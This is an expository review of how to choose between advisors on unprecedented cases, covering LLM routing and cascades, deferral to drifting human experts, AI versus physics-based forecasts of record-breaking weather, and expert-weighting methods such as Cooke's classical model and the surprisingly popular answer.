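Jitkrittum and colleagues derived the best possible rule for a cascade of two models, one cheap and one expensive. The cascade should send a question to the expensive model when that model's chance of being right exceeds the cheap model's by more than the cost of asking. Suppose this cost is equivalent to 10 percentage points of accuracy. On one question, the cheap model has a 60% chance of being right and the expensive one 95%. On another, the chances are 40% and 45%. The cascade should send only the first question to the expensive model, because the gain is 35 points on that question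 and only 5 on the other. A rule based only on the cheap model's confidence would send the second question before the first.

Software can rely on the first model's confidence alone to decide when to use a second model if the second is equally reliable on every question, because the second then helps most where the first is weakest. This method fails if the second model is a specialist, which may do even worse than the first outside its field. It also wastes money on questions whose recorded answers are partly random, since neither model can do well on those.

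Distribution shift causes a different failure. Suppose the cheap model is right 90% of the time on familiar questions when it reports 90% confidence. On a new kind of question, it still reports 90% confidence but is right only half the time. A cascade with a threshold of 80% would never consult the expensive model on these new questions, even if that model was nearly always right. Jitkrittum and colleagues found that a separate program trained to estimate the benefit of asking the second model works better than relying on confidence in cases of specialist models, noisy answers and distribution shift. But the program has to be trained on questions with known answers, so it can only prepare a cascade for kinds of question that somebody has already scored.

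### Deferring to an expert who changes

*Learning to defer* applies the same idea to a program and a person. The program learns both to classify cases and to decide which ones to hand to a human expert. In the standard version, it should hand over a case when the expert is at least as likely as the program to be right.

Comparing a program's confidence with an expert's average accuracy can lead to the wrong choice if the expert's accuracy changes over time. Suppose that a radiologist is right 90% of the time in the morning and 70% in the afternoon, which averages 80%. A program that is 75% sure of its own answer should hand the case over in the morning and keep it in the afternoon. If it uses the average, it hands the case over at both times. Mou and colleagues found such changes even in the simple task of labelling small photographs. Nine people in the dataset passed the official attention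 checks, yet their accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of their session.

One solution is to treat an expert's chance of being right as changing over time, and to estimate it from the expert's latest results. In simulations with experts whose accuracy drifted, this consistently beat a system that ignored time. But the program gets results only for the cases it sends to the expert, so in between it keeps using its last estimate. If a tired radiologist makes an error, the program may stop sending cases and so get no evidence that the radiologist has recovered. Sending an occasional case purely as a check would prevent this but cause some extra errors.

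Mou and colleagues assume that the expert changes while the task stays the same, but in the routing experiments the task changed and the models did not. Recent results help in judging a drifting expert because the next case is similar to the last one, but they are no more relevant than old results on the first case of a new kind.

### Models without a record

A newly released model has an empty column in the router's table, so the router has no prediction for it and can't choose it. A chooser that uses exponential weights would have to invent a starting weight for it. It is usually better to run the new model on the stored prompts and score its answers. A human advisor can't build up a record this way, since people already know how most past questions turned out. Testing a model is also fairly cheap. Perifanis and colleagues report costs that put GPT-5's answers to a whole test set at about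 $125. They add that a new model requires no change to the stored descriptions of the prompts, only new evidence of how well it performs on them.

The instant record can be flawed because the new model's training data may include the old prompts and their answers. This is more likely for a new model than for the older ones it competes with. The record also needs to be fairly large. Suppose a new model is three percentage points more accurate than the current favorite, and only one of the two is right on 20% of prompts. The lead then reaches two standard errors after about 900 prompts. Finding out which kinds of prompts the new model handles better takes a sample of that size for each kind.

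A written profile of a model is a poor substitute for this kind of data. Perifanis and colleagues gave a decision-making model anonymous profiles of the 20 candidates, compiled from past results, and asked it to pick one for each prompt. It chose correctly 68.8% of the time, compared with 72.6% for their own router and 69.2% for always using the best single model. Profiles based on a company's advertising rather than real scores would probably do worse.

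However thorough, this testing only gives the new model the same kind of record as the others, and that record doesn't cover a task that is also new. In that case, a small test on the task itself helps. In the earlier example, the router chose the medium model for written solutions because its data covered only multiple-choice questions. If someone had scored all three models on just ten written solutions, the large model would have come out ahead about nine times in ten, even after subtracting its cost. Running the ten prompts would cost about 25 cents, and someone would also need time to work out the right answers.

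### When no scores cover the task

If there is no time for even a small test, the software can use a default model, query several models, or decline to answer.

The case for a default model is strong when only accuracy matters. With *λ* set to zero, none of the routers that Torti and colleagues tested beat the best single model on removed benchmarks. On SPROUT, that model scored 0.8445 and the best router 0.8328. On RouterBench, several routers tied with it at 0.7921, apparently because they chose it for almost every prompt. A perfect choice for each prompt would have scored 0.98 on SPROUT and 0.92 on RouterBench, so the routers missed large potential gains.

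The default, the best single model, is itself chosen by track record. On both collections, it did almost exactly as well on removed benchmarks as on familiar ones when cost didn't count, but not when cost counted. At *λ* = 75 on RouterBench, the default scored 0.65 with records from the prompt's own benchmark and 0.50 without them. Past scores reliably identified the most accurate model but not the one that gave the best value, probably because the length and price of an answer vary so much between tasks. Most of the gains from the two remedies also came at values of *λ* above zero. It is therefore sensible to use the strongest model on an unfamiliar task and accept the cost, at least until some scores are available.

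Asking several models costs even more. In the example, asking all three would cost 2.5 cents per prompt, compared with 2 cents for the large model alone, and the two weaker models could outvote the large one. The main benefit is that disagreement among the models serves as a warning. But all nine models were wrong on 12.8% of the prompts that Varshney and colleagues collected, so no way of choosing among their answers would have helped on those prompts.

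Declining to answer makes sense if a person can take over, but the software needs a way to decide when to decline. Perifanis and colleagues tested a rule that rejects a prompt when the answers to their 16 descriptive questions are too uncertain. On familiar data, this uncertainty predicted the router's bad choices slightly better than the router's own confidence did. They then fixed a threshold on familiar data and applied it to domains excluded from training. The rule rejected about 3% of the prompts, and accuracy on the rest rose from 65.32% to 65.38%. These figures imply that the router would have been right on roughly 63% of the rejected prompts, so those prompts were only slightly harder than the rest.

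Perifanis and colleagues point out that the rule measures how clearly the software can describe a prompt, not how much evidence it has about the models' performance on such prompts. A router can describe a mathematics problem clearly even if it has no scores for mathematics. An alternative rule, rejecting any prompt that has no close neighbors among the scored ones, would catch prompts that look strange but miss the school mathematics problems in RouterBench. Those problems had plenty of neighbors in a multiple-choice exam, but the models' scores on that exam were a poor guide to their performance on the problems.

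## AI and physics-based forecasts of record-breaking weather

Forecasts of unprecedented weather can be checked within days, unlike the extinction forecasts. Every year many places have hotter, colder or windier days than any in the previous decades, so researchers can compare forecasters on thousands of new cases. The same forecasters also have long track records on ordinary days.

The two main kinds of forecasting model are physics-based and AI. Physics-based models start from the current state of the atmosphere and use the equations of motion to calculate how it will change. Most AI models don't use these equations and instead learn from about 40 years of past weather how one state of the atmosphere tends to follow another. AI models now have the better average record. Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*,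 review 73 studies and note that an AI model called GraphCast beat HRES, the high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), on 90% of 1,380 measures. Many researchers consider HRES the leading physics-based model.

Many people would still expect physics-based models to do better in unprecedented weather. The statistician Sebastian Engelke argues in KIT's *Physics-based Weather Models More Reliable Than AI for Extreme Events* (2026) that neural networks have difficulty predicting values beyond those in their training data, whereas the laws of physics still hold when the atmosphere enters a new state. More generally, an advisor who models causes should extrapolate better than one who has learned from past patterns. If that is right, someone choosing between them can tell in advance when to disregard the better average record.

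### Record-breaking days in 2020

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared AI and physics-based forecasts of record-breaking weather on all land outside Antarctica. They divided the land into 244,450 cells, each up to 28 km across, and found the highest temperature in each cell for each calendar month from 1979 to 2017, the main training period of the AI models. Any higher value in 2020 counted as a heat record, so even a mild day in January could set one. They defined cold and wind records in the same way. This gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. There were far fewer separate events, because one heatwave can break records in many neighboring cells for days.

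With two forecasts a day for every cell, heat records made up about one case in 1,100. Even if a model's squared error were ten times as large on those cases as on the rest, its average squared error would rise by less than 1%. A model's average error therefore contains almost no information about its accuracy on record-breaking days.

Across all days, GraphCast and another AI model, FuXi, predicted temperature better than HRES at most ranges. A third, Pangu-Weather, did not, but all three predicted wind better than HRES. On record-breaking days, however, HRES had smaller errors than every AI model for heat, cold and wind at nearly all ranges, and its advantage was largest in forecasts for the next few days. Zhang and colleagues found the same reversal for 2018.

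The AI models' errors also grew almost in proportion to the margin of the record. They behaved as if each place had a soft ceiling near its old maximum, so that a day 5° above the old record produced a much larger error than a day 1° above it. HRES's errors grew far less. This is what one would expect if the AI models could not extrapolate. (The version of GraphCast behind the 2020 forecasts had also trained on 2018 and 2019, so some of these records were not new to it. That should have helped it, and it still lost.)

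### The forecaster's dilemma

Scoring forecasters only on days when a record occurred can make a worse forecaster look better. Suppose a town has 100 summer days, of which 10 reach 40° and the rest reach 30°. A careful forecaster can narrow the hot days down to 20 candidates, which include all 10. She forecasts 35° on those 20 days and 30° on the others, so her average error is 1°. An alarmist forecasts 40° every day and has an average error of 9°. But on the 10 hot days alone, the careful forecaster is off by 5° each time and the alarmist is exactly right.

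Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) named the problem in *Forecaster's Dilemma* and showed that even an ideal forecast can score worse than an exaggerated one when only extreme outcomes are counted. They simulated 10,000 outcomes and compared the ideal forecast with an "extremist" version that was always two and a half standard deviations too high. Over all outcomes, the mean squared error was 0.67 for the ideal forecast and 6.96 for the extremist one. On the largest 5% of outcomes, it was 2.12 for the ideal forecast and 1.61 for the extremist one.

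The public often judges forecasters this way. After the 2008 crash, the press paid great attention to economists who had predicted it, much as the official inquiry sought out Cornwall Capital. After the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, an Italian court convicted six scientists of manslaughter for not warning the public, though they were later acquitted. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes how forecasters gain by exaggerating the risk if people check forecasts only after disasters, since nobody counts the false alarms.

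Lerch and colleagues recommend selecting cases by the forecasts rather than the outcomes. Zhang and colleagues did this as a check, using only cases in which both HRES and GraphCast had predicted a record. HRES still did better, though on a much smaller set. But this check leaves out every false alarm that HRES alone raised, so it can't show whether HRES predicted records too often.

Another of their checks does more to answer the objection. They shifted each model's forecasts up or down, so that a model that had predicted few records could predict as many as one that had predicted many, and counted both misses and false alarms. When HRES and an AI model caught the same share of records, HRES's predictions of records were more often right, which a tendency to predict more records would not explain by itself.

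### Misses and false alarms

Two replies appeared in October 2026, one of them partly from the same researchers. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared HRES with three AI models on the records of 2022, using the same reference data for all four. For each model, the table gives the share of records it missed, then the share of its predicted records that didn't happen.

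| Model | Heat: missed / false | Cold: missed / false | Wind: missed / false |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics) | 47% / 65% | 49% / 46% | 62% / 62% |
| Aurora (AI) | 73% / 29% | 65% / 22% | 90% / 36% |
| GraphCast (AI) | 70% / 50% | 70% / 37% | 91% / 68% |
| Pangu-Weather (AI) | 82% / 50% | 94% / 43% | 96% / 76% |

HRES caught the most records of every type, but Aurora's predictions of records were much more reliable. Out of every 1,000 heat records, HRES caught about 531 and raised 990 false alarms, while Aurora caught 268 and raised 112. HRES thus raised 878 more false alarms to catch 263 more records, or 3.3 for each. Someone who must choose between the two forecasts as they stand should prefer HRES if missing a heat record does more harm than 3.3 false alarms. For cold and wind the figure is about two. A city would probably choose HRES if it only had to open some air-conditioned halls,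 but might not if it had to evacuate a hospital. Messori and colleagues describe a similar result for less extreme weather, where HRES was worth more when protection was cheap and ECMWF's own AI model was worth more when it was expensive.

The choice of score also affects which forecasts rank higher. When Biegert and colleagues scored only the cases where a record occurred, HRES generally beat the AI models, as it had in the earlier study. They then used a score that covers all cases and penalizes a false alarm three times as heavily as an equally large miss. On that score, HRES did much worse than all three AI models at longer ranges.

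They also corrected each model's forecasts statistically before comparing them, which removes the effect of forecasts that tend to be too extreme or too moderate. Most of the differences then disappeared, although Pangu-Weather still performed worse. All the models' forecasts seem to contain roughly the same information about records. This finding is hard to reconcile with HRES's advantage in the earlier check, which also adjusted for how extreme the forecasts were, but the two studies covered different years and partly different models.

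The correction used the outcomes of 2022, so nobody could have applied it in advance. A forecaster in 2021 could have done something similar with earlier records, for example by issuing a warning whenever Aurora's forecast came within a degree of the old maximum. That works only if the model underestimates the next records by as much as it did the last ones.

### Comparing probabilities

The other reply, *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026), argues that the comparison was unfair. The AI models in the earlier study give a single number and were trained to minimize their average squared error, which they do best by forecasting the mean of the possible outcomes, as the careful forecaster did when she said 35°. HRES instead calculates one possible future, which can be extreme. Wessel and colleagues conclude that HRES has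 smaller errors on records because of the kind of forecast it makes, not because its forecasts are better.

That can't be the whole explanation. Imagine a third forecaster who says either 30° or 40° at random on each of the 20 candidate days. On the hot days he is right half the time and 10° off otherwise, so his average squared error is 50, compared with 25 for the forecaster who says 35°. Squared error is convex, so averaging several forecasts never does worse than picking one at random, even on record-breaking days. HRES therefore can't owe its advantage on those days simply to being a single run. It must either forecast too hot in general or contain better information about those days. Forecasting too hot is at least part of the answer for heat, since HRES predicted about 52% more heat records in 2022 than occurred.

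Wessel and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing *ensembles*, sets of forecasts that together represent the range of possible outcomes. ECMWF's physics-based ensemble had 50 forecasts, and the ensemble from Google's AI model WeatherNext2 had 64. Between 39% and 45% of the heat records over land in 2022 were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, depending on how far ahead the forecasts were made. For WeatherNext2, the share was 9% to 17%.

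These percentages come only from cases where a record occurred, so the forecaster's dilemma also applies to them, and an ensemble that always forecast too much heat would score well. But the Brier score, which covers all cases, gave the same ranking. For forecasts three days ahead, WeatherNext2's score for heat records was 24% better than the physics-based ensemble's. WeatherNext2's probabilities were also about right overall, whereas 48% more records occurred than the physics-based ensemble's probabilities implied. ECMWF's ensemble therefore predicted too few heat records, although its single forecast predicted too many, so evidence about one physics-based forecast may not apply to another, even from the same centre.

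A simple statistical correction, fitted to forecasts from 2018 and 2019, reduced the share of records that exceeded every member of the physics-based ensemble to between 9% and 16%. Much of the ensemble's failure therefore came from bias and too narrow a range, which past forecasts were enough to correct. The corrected ensemble still had a worse Brier score than WeatherNext2. In this comparison, the AI model's average performance was a good guide to its performance on records, because its lead was about as large there as on ordinary days.

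Even after the event, which days counted as record-breaking depended on the dataset. Wessel and colleagues mostly used the starting conditions of HRES as the truth, which contained 795,818 heat records in 2022. ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that most AI models train on, contained 622,799. Only 317,268 were in both. When ERA5 served as the truth, the AI models' lead shrank, and at some forecast ranges the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records. When forecasts were compared with measurements from 5,778 weather stations, the AI models were ahead again, but by less than with HRES. WeatherNext2's Brier score for records was 10% better than the physics-based ensemble's three days ahead and 19% better three and a half days ahead.

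The study covers one variable in one year and doesn't rule out that AI models extrapolate poorly. Messori and colleagues still find that physics-based models generally do better on records. Their review covers only journal articles, so it includes neither reply. Few of its 73 studies examined records, and almost all of those that did used AI models that give a single number. For heat, the ensemble results seem the better guide for someone choosing between AI and physics-based forecasts now. No comparable test of ensembles exists yet for record wind and cold.

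### Removing the strongest storms

When an AI model fails to forecast a record-breaking day, the cause may be that its training data held nothing as extreme, or that such days are hard to forecast for other reasons. Natural records can't show which. To separate the two explanations, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, trained the AI model FourCastNet several times on different versions of the same weather history. One version left out every moment when a tropical storm of roughly Category 3 or above was active anywhere, about a quarter of the data. Another left out a random quarter but kept the strong storms. They then tested the models on 20 storms of Category 5, the highest category.

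A storm's central pressure falls as it strengthens. In these data, Category 5 meant a pressure below 970 hectopascals, and the reduced history contained no tropical pressure below 988. The model trained on that history barely went below 980 in its forecasts. When it started from a storm already stronger than any in its training data, it predicted that the storm would weaken. The model trained with a random quarter of the history removed did about as well as one trained on the full history, so the smaller amount of data did not explain these errors.

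The models did about equally well on global weather, weak storms and the paths of strong storms, so nobody could have told them apart by their ordinary track records. The failing model's forecasts contained no sign that anything was wrong, and anyone relying on them would have expected a moderate storm when a devastating one was coming.

Sun and colleagues also trained models on data with strong storms removed from only one ocean, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic. These models could predict some Category 5 storms in that ocean, apparently because they had learned from strong storms in the other. Deep low-pressure systems outside the tropics were always in the training data but did not help. Their pressure is just as low, but they get their energy in a different way, so they are a poor precedent for Category 5 storms.

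A storm can also be unprecedented in one respect and ordinary in another. Its path depends mostly on large-scale winds that are not rare, which may be why AI models predict paths well. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext2, predicted storm positions better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025. But FGN tended to underestimate the storms' peak winds, and the ECMWF ensemble came closer. The advantage on paths can disappear when the path is unusual. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather predicted typhoon tracks better than physics-based models overall, but worse for the few typhoons that turned suddenly.

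### Precedents from other places

In April 2024 the AI model GraphCast did well at forecasting rainfall that was unprecedented for the area. A storm over the United Arab Emirates brought up to 259.5 mm of rain in 24 hours, reportedly a national record, according to *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates* by Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier. Dubai's airport received about a year and a half's worth of rain. Averaged over a 100 km square around the city, rainfall peaked at 60 mm in 12 hours, while the highest such value in the AI models' training data was 33 mm. GraphCast predicted 55 mm five days ahead and about 41 mm eight days ahead.

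*Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) suggests that GraphCast had learned from similar storms elsewhere, which the paper calls *translocation*. The training data contained many storms of the same type, with at least as much rain, in other parts of the northern hemisphere. GraphCast's forecast for Dubai also responded to conditions across a large part of the globe, so it could have learned from distant places. This evidence is indirect. A proper test would retrain GraphCast without those storms, which the researchers considered too expensive.

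Two further results suggest that lack of precedent is often not the main difficulty. GraphCast predicted only 30 to 60 mm of rain for five other storms that produced 90 to 100 mm, although its training data included a similar storm with 126 mm. FuXi's forecast for Dubai stayed below the old local maximum five days ahead but reached 44 mm one day ahead. The training data were the same both times, so the earlier shortfall came largely from FuXi's tendency to smooth out small, intense features at longer ranges.

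The Dubai storm was unprecedented for the city but fairly ordinary for storms of its type, so how new a case is depends on what it is compared with. The records of 2020 and 2022 were also local, and many of them probably had close precedents in another place or month. That may help explain why AI ensembles did so well on heat, but it also makes those tests weak evidence of how the models would handle weather that is new everywhere. The AI model failed in the experiment without strong storms, which comes closer to testing that case.

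### How much the physics helps

Physics-based forecasts follow only partly from laws that hold everywhere, contrary to what the argument for causal models assumes. The models can't calculate every cloud or gust, so they use approximations for processes smaller than a grid cell. Messori and colleagues note that approximations which work well in most weather may do worse in extremes. A causal advisor can therefore also depend on familiar conditions.

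AI and physics-based models each did better on a different part of the forecast for a cold front that crossed the American High Plains in December 2022. In places the temperature fell by more than 34 °C in 12 hours. Three to four days ahead, AI models predicted the front's timing and location better than the physics-based models in use, which moved it too slowly. Someone deciding when to bring in cattle would therefore have done better with the AI forecast. Researchers who studied the front suspect that the AI models had learned how fast such fronts usually travel. But only the physics-based models with a fine grid came close to predicting how sharply the temperature would drop.

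An AI weather model that behaves more like the real atmosphere can be less accurate. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) compared versions of Pangu-Weather with different time steps. In the real atmosphere, tiny disturbances grow quickly and spread to larger scales. The version with one-hour steps roughly reproduced this, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 days for the version with 24-hour steps, which did not reproduce it. The one-hour version also needs 24 times as many steps, each of which can add error, so its realism may not be the only reason for the difference. Hassanzadeh and colleagues suggest that AI models gain accuracy by learning the average effect of small disturbances without calculating them. They also ask whether the missing physics is part of the reason such models struggle with unprecedented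 extremes. If so, the same simplification would improve a model's average record and make that record a worse guide to new conditions.

AI and physics-based models are not fully independent advisors. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) points out that AI forecasts rely on physics-based models for their training data and, in most cases, for their starting conditions. Even an AI model that beats HRES has learned from a record of past weather that a physics-based model helped reconstruct.

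This dependence may also offer a remedy, because researchers could add simulated events to an AI model's training data. Physics-based models can simulate heatwaves and storms stronger than any in the historical record. The AI model would then have examples of events that have never happened, though these would be only as reliable as the physics used to simulate them. Messori and colleagues describe this approach as largely untested.

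## Evidence of expertise other than past accuracy

People choosing between advisors on a new disease or a new financial product often have to decide before anyone can check the advisors' predictions about it. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use when two experts disagree: their arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and track records. When the track records don't cover the new case, the layperson has to rely on the other four, or on methods that look for signs of knowledge in the advisors' answers.

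### Arguments, credentials and interests

An expert's arguments are attractive as evidence because they address the new question itself. But a layperson usually can't tell whether the premises are true or how strongly they support the conclusion. Goldman suggests judging the exchange as a whole. If one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered, the first probably knows more, even if the listener can't assess any single answer. He adds that quick, smooth replies are weak evidence, because skilled debaters and coached witnesses can also produce them.

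In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Levy (2024) doubts that laypeople can use even this evidence well. In a dispute over climate change, a well-prepared industry spokesman will usually sound more convincing than a scientist who rarely debates. Levy argues that Goldman's criteria help people extend trust from sources they already trust to new ones, but don't help them find out whom to trust in the first place, so someone who starts out trusting the wrong people will end up trusting more of them.

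This is a strong objection to laypeople judging a whole debate, but they can sometimes check a single important premise. An investor who couldn't analyse a CDO could still have questioned the rating agencies' assumption about house prices. It takes less expertise to ask which assumptions an answer rests on, and whether they still hold, than to judge which side has the better argument.

Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement, since the people who award them are satisfied that the candidate has mastered the field. Credentials get their authority largely from track records. Laypeople can verify that some experts have often been right, and those experts then train and certify others. Credentials therefore extend the authority of a record to more people, but only on the kinds of question the record covers. A degree in virology shows that someone knows how earlier viruses behaved. If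 a new virus behaves differently, the degree is no better a guide than the field's record, though it still helps to rule out people who know nothing about viruses.

An advisor's interests are often easier to check, and a motive to shade the truth can affect answers to new questions as well as old ones. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organizations had unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of the gap may exist because companies pay for studies of drugs they already have reason to think work. In the mortgage case, the agencies' fees gave outsiders a reason for doubt that the agencies' reputation did not. But a conflict of interest is only a reason to trust an answer less, and often both sides have one. Outsiders also have much more trouble noticing a bias that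 a whole field shares, such as exaggerating its evidence to attract funding.

### When agreement counts

Goldman shows that the strength of expert agreement as evidence depends on how the experts came to agree. Suppose an expert is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, whichever answer is true. If the two answers seemed equally likely beforehand, the expert's "yes" raises the odds of "yes" to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. A second expert who is equally accurate and reaches the same answer independently raises the odds to 16 to 1, or about 94%. But if the second expert believes whatever the first one says, the odds stay at 4 to 1.

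In general, the second expert's agreement multiplies the odds by

P(second agrees, given that the first is right) / P(second agrees, given that the first is wrong).

If the second expert agrees 90% of the time when the first is right and 50% of the time when the first is wrong, agreement multiplies the odds that the first is right by 1.8, to 7.2 to 1, or a probability of 88%. Three independent experts of this quality, with combined odds of 64 to 1, outweigh a hundred followers of a single opponent, whose combined opinion gives odds of 4 to 1.

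Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption, and that agreement can sometimes count as evidence even when it isn't independent. It could count, for instance, if followers choose their leader for good reasons. If a hundred doctors have each looked into a colleague's work before deciding to rely on it, their deference is some evidence that the colleague is reliable.

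Levy makes the more practical objection that a layperson can't easily check whether a consensus is "groupthink". Scientists have to rely on one another all the time, and only someone who knows the field can tell when they do so too much. A new question adds to the problem, because experts who have never met may still have learned from the same past cases. They would then tend to agree whether or not those cases were a good guide to the new one.

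### Cooke's classical model

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a more formal way to test experts who have no record on the real question. In his *classical model*, experts also answer *seed questions* from their field. The analyst knows the answers to these questions or will soon learn them, but the experts don't know them. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) describes the steps.

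1. For every question, each expert gives a median and a range. The true answer should fall below the range 5% of the time, in its lower part (up to the median) 45% of the time, in its upper part 45% of the time, and above it 5% of the time.
2. The analyst counts how many true answers to the seed questions fell in each of these four intervals. The expert's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss the expected shares by at least this much through chance.
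3. The analyst also gives each expert an information score, which is higher when the expert concentrates the probability in a small part of the possible range.
4. The expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. Experts whose calibration score is below a chosen cut-off get no weight.
5. The analyst averages the experts' probabilities on the real question, using these weights.

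The calibration score compares *s*, the observed share of true answers in each interval, with *p*, the expected share. With *M* seed questions, the analyst adds up *s* ln(*s*/*p*) over the four intervals and multiplies the sum by 2*M*. The score is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds this number. For the information score, the analyst adds up *p* ln(*p*/*r*) over the same intervals, where *r* is the fraction of the possible range that the interval covers.

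Here is an example with three experts and ten seed questions about percentages. For simplicity, the information scores are for a median of 50% and ranges of 30–70%, 40–60% and 45–55%.

| Expert | True answers below, lower part, upper part, above | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 50% |
| Sharper | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 0.39 | 1.15 | 0.45 | 50% |
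| Overconfident | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.76 | 0.003 | 0.3% |

Suppose the real question is whether a new parasite will kill more than half of the oysters in a bay. The cautious expert puts the chance at 40%, the sharper one at 10% and the overconfident one at 95%. The weighted average is 25%, compared with 48% if all three count equally.

The overconfident expert loses nearly all influence because six of the ten true answers fell outside the expert's ranges, which should miss only one in ten. The information score mainly affects how weight is divided among experts who are reasonably well calibrated. Without it, an expert could get a high weight by giving ranges too wide to be useful, and people can pass some calibration tests without knowing the subject at all.

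Small differences in calibration mean little with so few questions. In one of Hanea and Nane's examples, two experts give the same ranges for ten questions and differ only in four medians. The expert whose four medians are exactly right scores 0.39, while the other scores 0.83. The method puts a true answer that equals the median in the lower interval, so too many answers end up there.

But large differences are common. Of 322 experts in studies before 2006, 73% had a calibration score below 0.05. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 later studies were statistically accurate. Organizations had chosen these people for their expertise, so a good reputation doesn't guarantee that someone knows the limits of their knowledge.

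### Do the weights help on other questions?

As McAndrew and colleagues note, there is no accepted theory of how best to combine experts' judgments, so the case for Cooke's weights depends on tests. The answers to the questions experts are consulted on rarely become known, and early tests scored the combined forecast on the same seed questions that had set the weights. To check whether performance weights kept their advantage on other questions, the decision analyst Robert Clemen left out one seed question at a time and predicted its answer using weights from the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, but chance alone would produce a result at least this good about 21% of the time.

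Cooke replied that testing his method by leaving out one question at a time is unfair, and gave a coin-tossing example. One expert says that heads has an 80% chance and the other says 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both have done equally well, so they get equal weights and the combined forecast is 50%. If the analyst leaves out one tail, the remaining tosses favor the first expert by 4 to 1, and the forecast for the omitted toss gives tails only a 32% chance. If the analyst leaves out a head, the forecast gives heads only a 32% chance, so the method looks bad in both cases.

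The reply shows that Clemen's test can understate the method's value. But the effect is large here because the two experts are equally good and the questions can't tell them apart. If one expert were clearly better, leaving out one toss would have little effect.

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, ran a larger test on 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. They set the weights using about 80% of the seed questions and scored the combined forecast on the rest, for every possible split of that size. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times. They also did better in 54 of 73 studies when the test used all sizes of split and included 40 earlier studies. On the held-out questions, the combined score was on average 1.4 times as high as with equal weights, compared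 with 3.4 times on the questions used to set the weights.

This advantage came from narrower ranges, not from better calibration. On held-out questions, the performance-weighted forecast had about twice the information score of the equally weighted one, but about three quarters of its calibration score. Colson and Cooke consider that loss small, since individual experts' calibration scores often differ by factors of thousands. Accepting somewhat worse calibration for a narrower range may be reasonable on familiar questions, but it is riskier on an unprecedented one, where experts may already be too confident.

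The test also used the same product of scores that the method is designed to maximize, and Cooke was evaluating his own method. However, an independent measure gave a similar result in an earlier analysis of 62 studies, where the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equally weighted one in 74% of 75 million held-out predictions. Those predictions came from repeatedly splitting the same studies, so they amount to far fewer than 75 million separate pieces of evidence. Other researchers found a significant advantage for performance weighting in 28 studies but not in 40, though Colson and Cooke found large discrepancies between those researchers' figures and the ones from Cooke's own software.

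### Seed questions for a new situation

All these tests split a study's seed questions without regard to type, so they can't show that the weights carry over to a new kind of situation. That depends on how closely the seed questions resemble the real question.

Hanea and Nane prefer seed questions about the subject being forecast, with answers that will appear soon after the experts reply. For a forecast of how many European children will be unvaccinated in 2030, an analyst could ask about the most recent years just before the official figures come out. Questions about a related subject are less desirable, but they may be the only option in a new situation. When researchers needed to know how the parasite *Bonamia ostreae* would affect the oyster *Ostrea chilensis*, nobody had data on that combination, so the researchers asked about the same parasite in another oyster and a related parasite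 in the same oyster.

Those questions test what experts know about the parasite and about the oyster separately. They are a good basis for weighting the experts if the damage depends mostly on one or the other, but a poor one if it depends on how the two interact. So a good seed question should require the same difficult reasoning step as the new question, even if the subject differs. For example, an analyst could ask about earlier cases in which a parasite reached a new host, giving experts only the facts available at the time. That would at least test whether they widen their ranges when they have to extrapolate.

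The format of the question matters too. Hanea and Nane cite two studies that compared how well experts estimated single quantities with how well they judged the dependence between quantities. Experts who did better at one task tended to do worse at the other, so weighting them by their performance on one would have been misleading for the other.

In a common variant of the model, an expert's weight also varies by question and falls when the expert gives a wide range. This helps in a new case by reducing the influence of experts who recognize that they are out of their depth, but it doesn't reduce the influence of those who fail to notice that anything has changed.

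### The surprisingly popular answer

Other methods replace seed questions with one extra answer from each person. Drazen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed asking people for their own answer and for a prediction of how many others will agree, then choosing the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

*Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (Rutchick, Ross and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the method with the question of whether Reno, Nevada, is east or west of Los Angeles. Most people say east, since most of Nevada is east of most of California, but Reno is farther west. Suppose 30% of people know this and expect only 15% of others to say west. The other 70% say east and expect 10% to say west. The average prediction for "west" is 0.3 × 15% + 0.7 × 10% = 11.5%. The actual share is 30%, so "west" is surprisingly popular and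 the method picks it, although a majority vote would pick "east".

The method works here because people who know the answer also know the common mistake, while those who make the mistake don't realize there is another view. But by design it favors any minority view that is more common than people think, including a false one.

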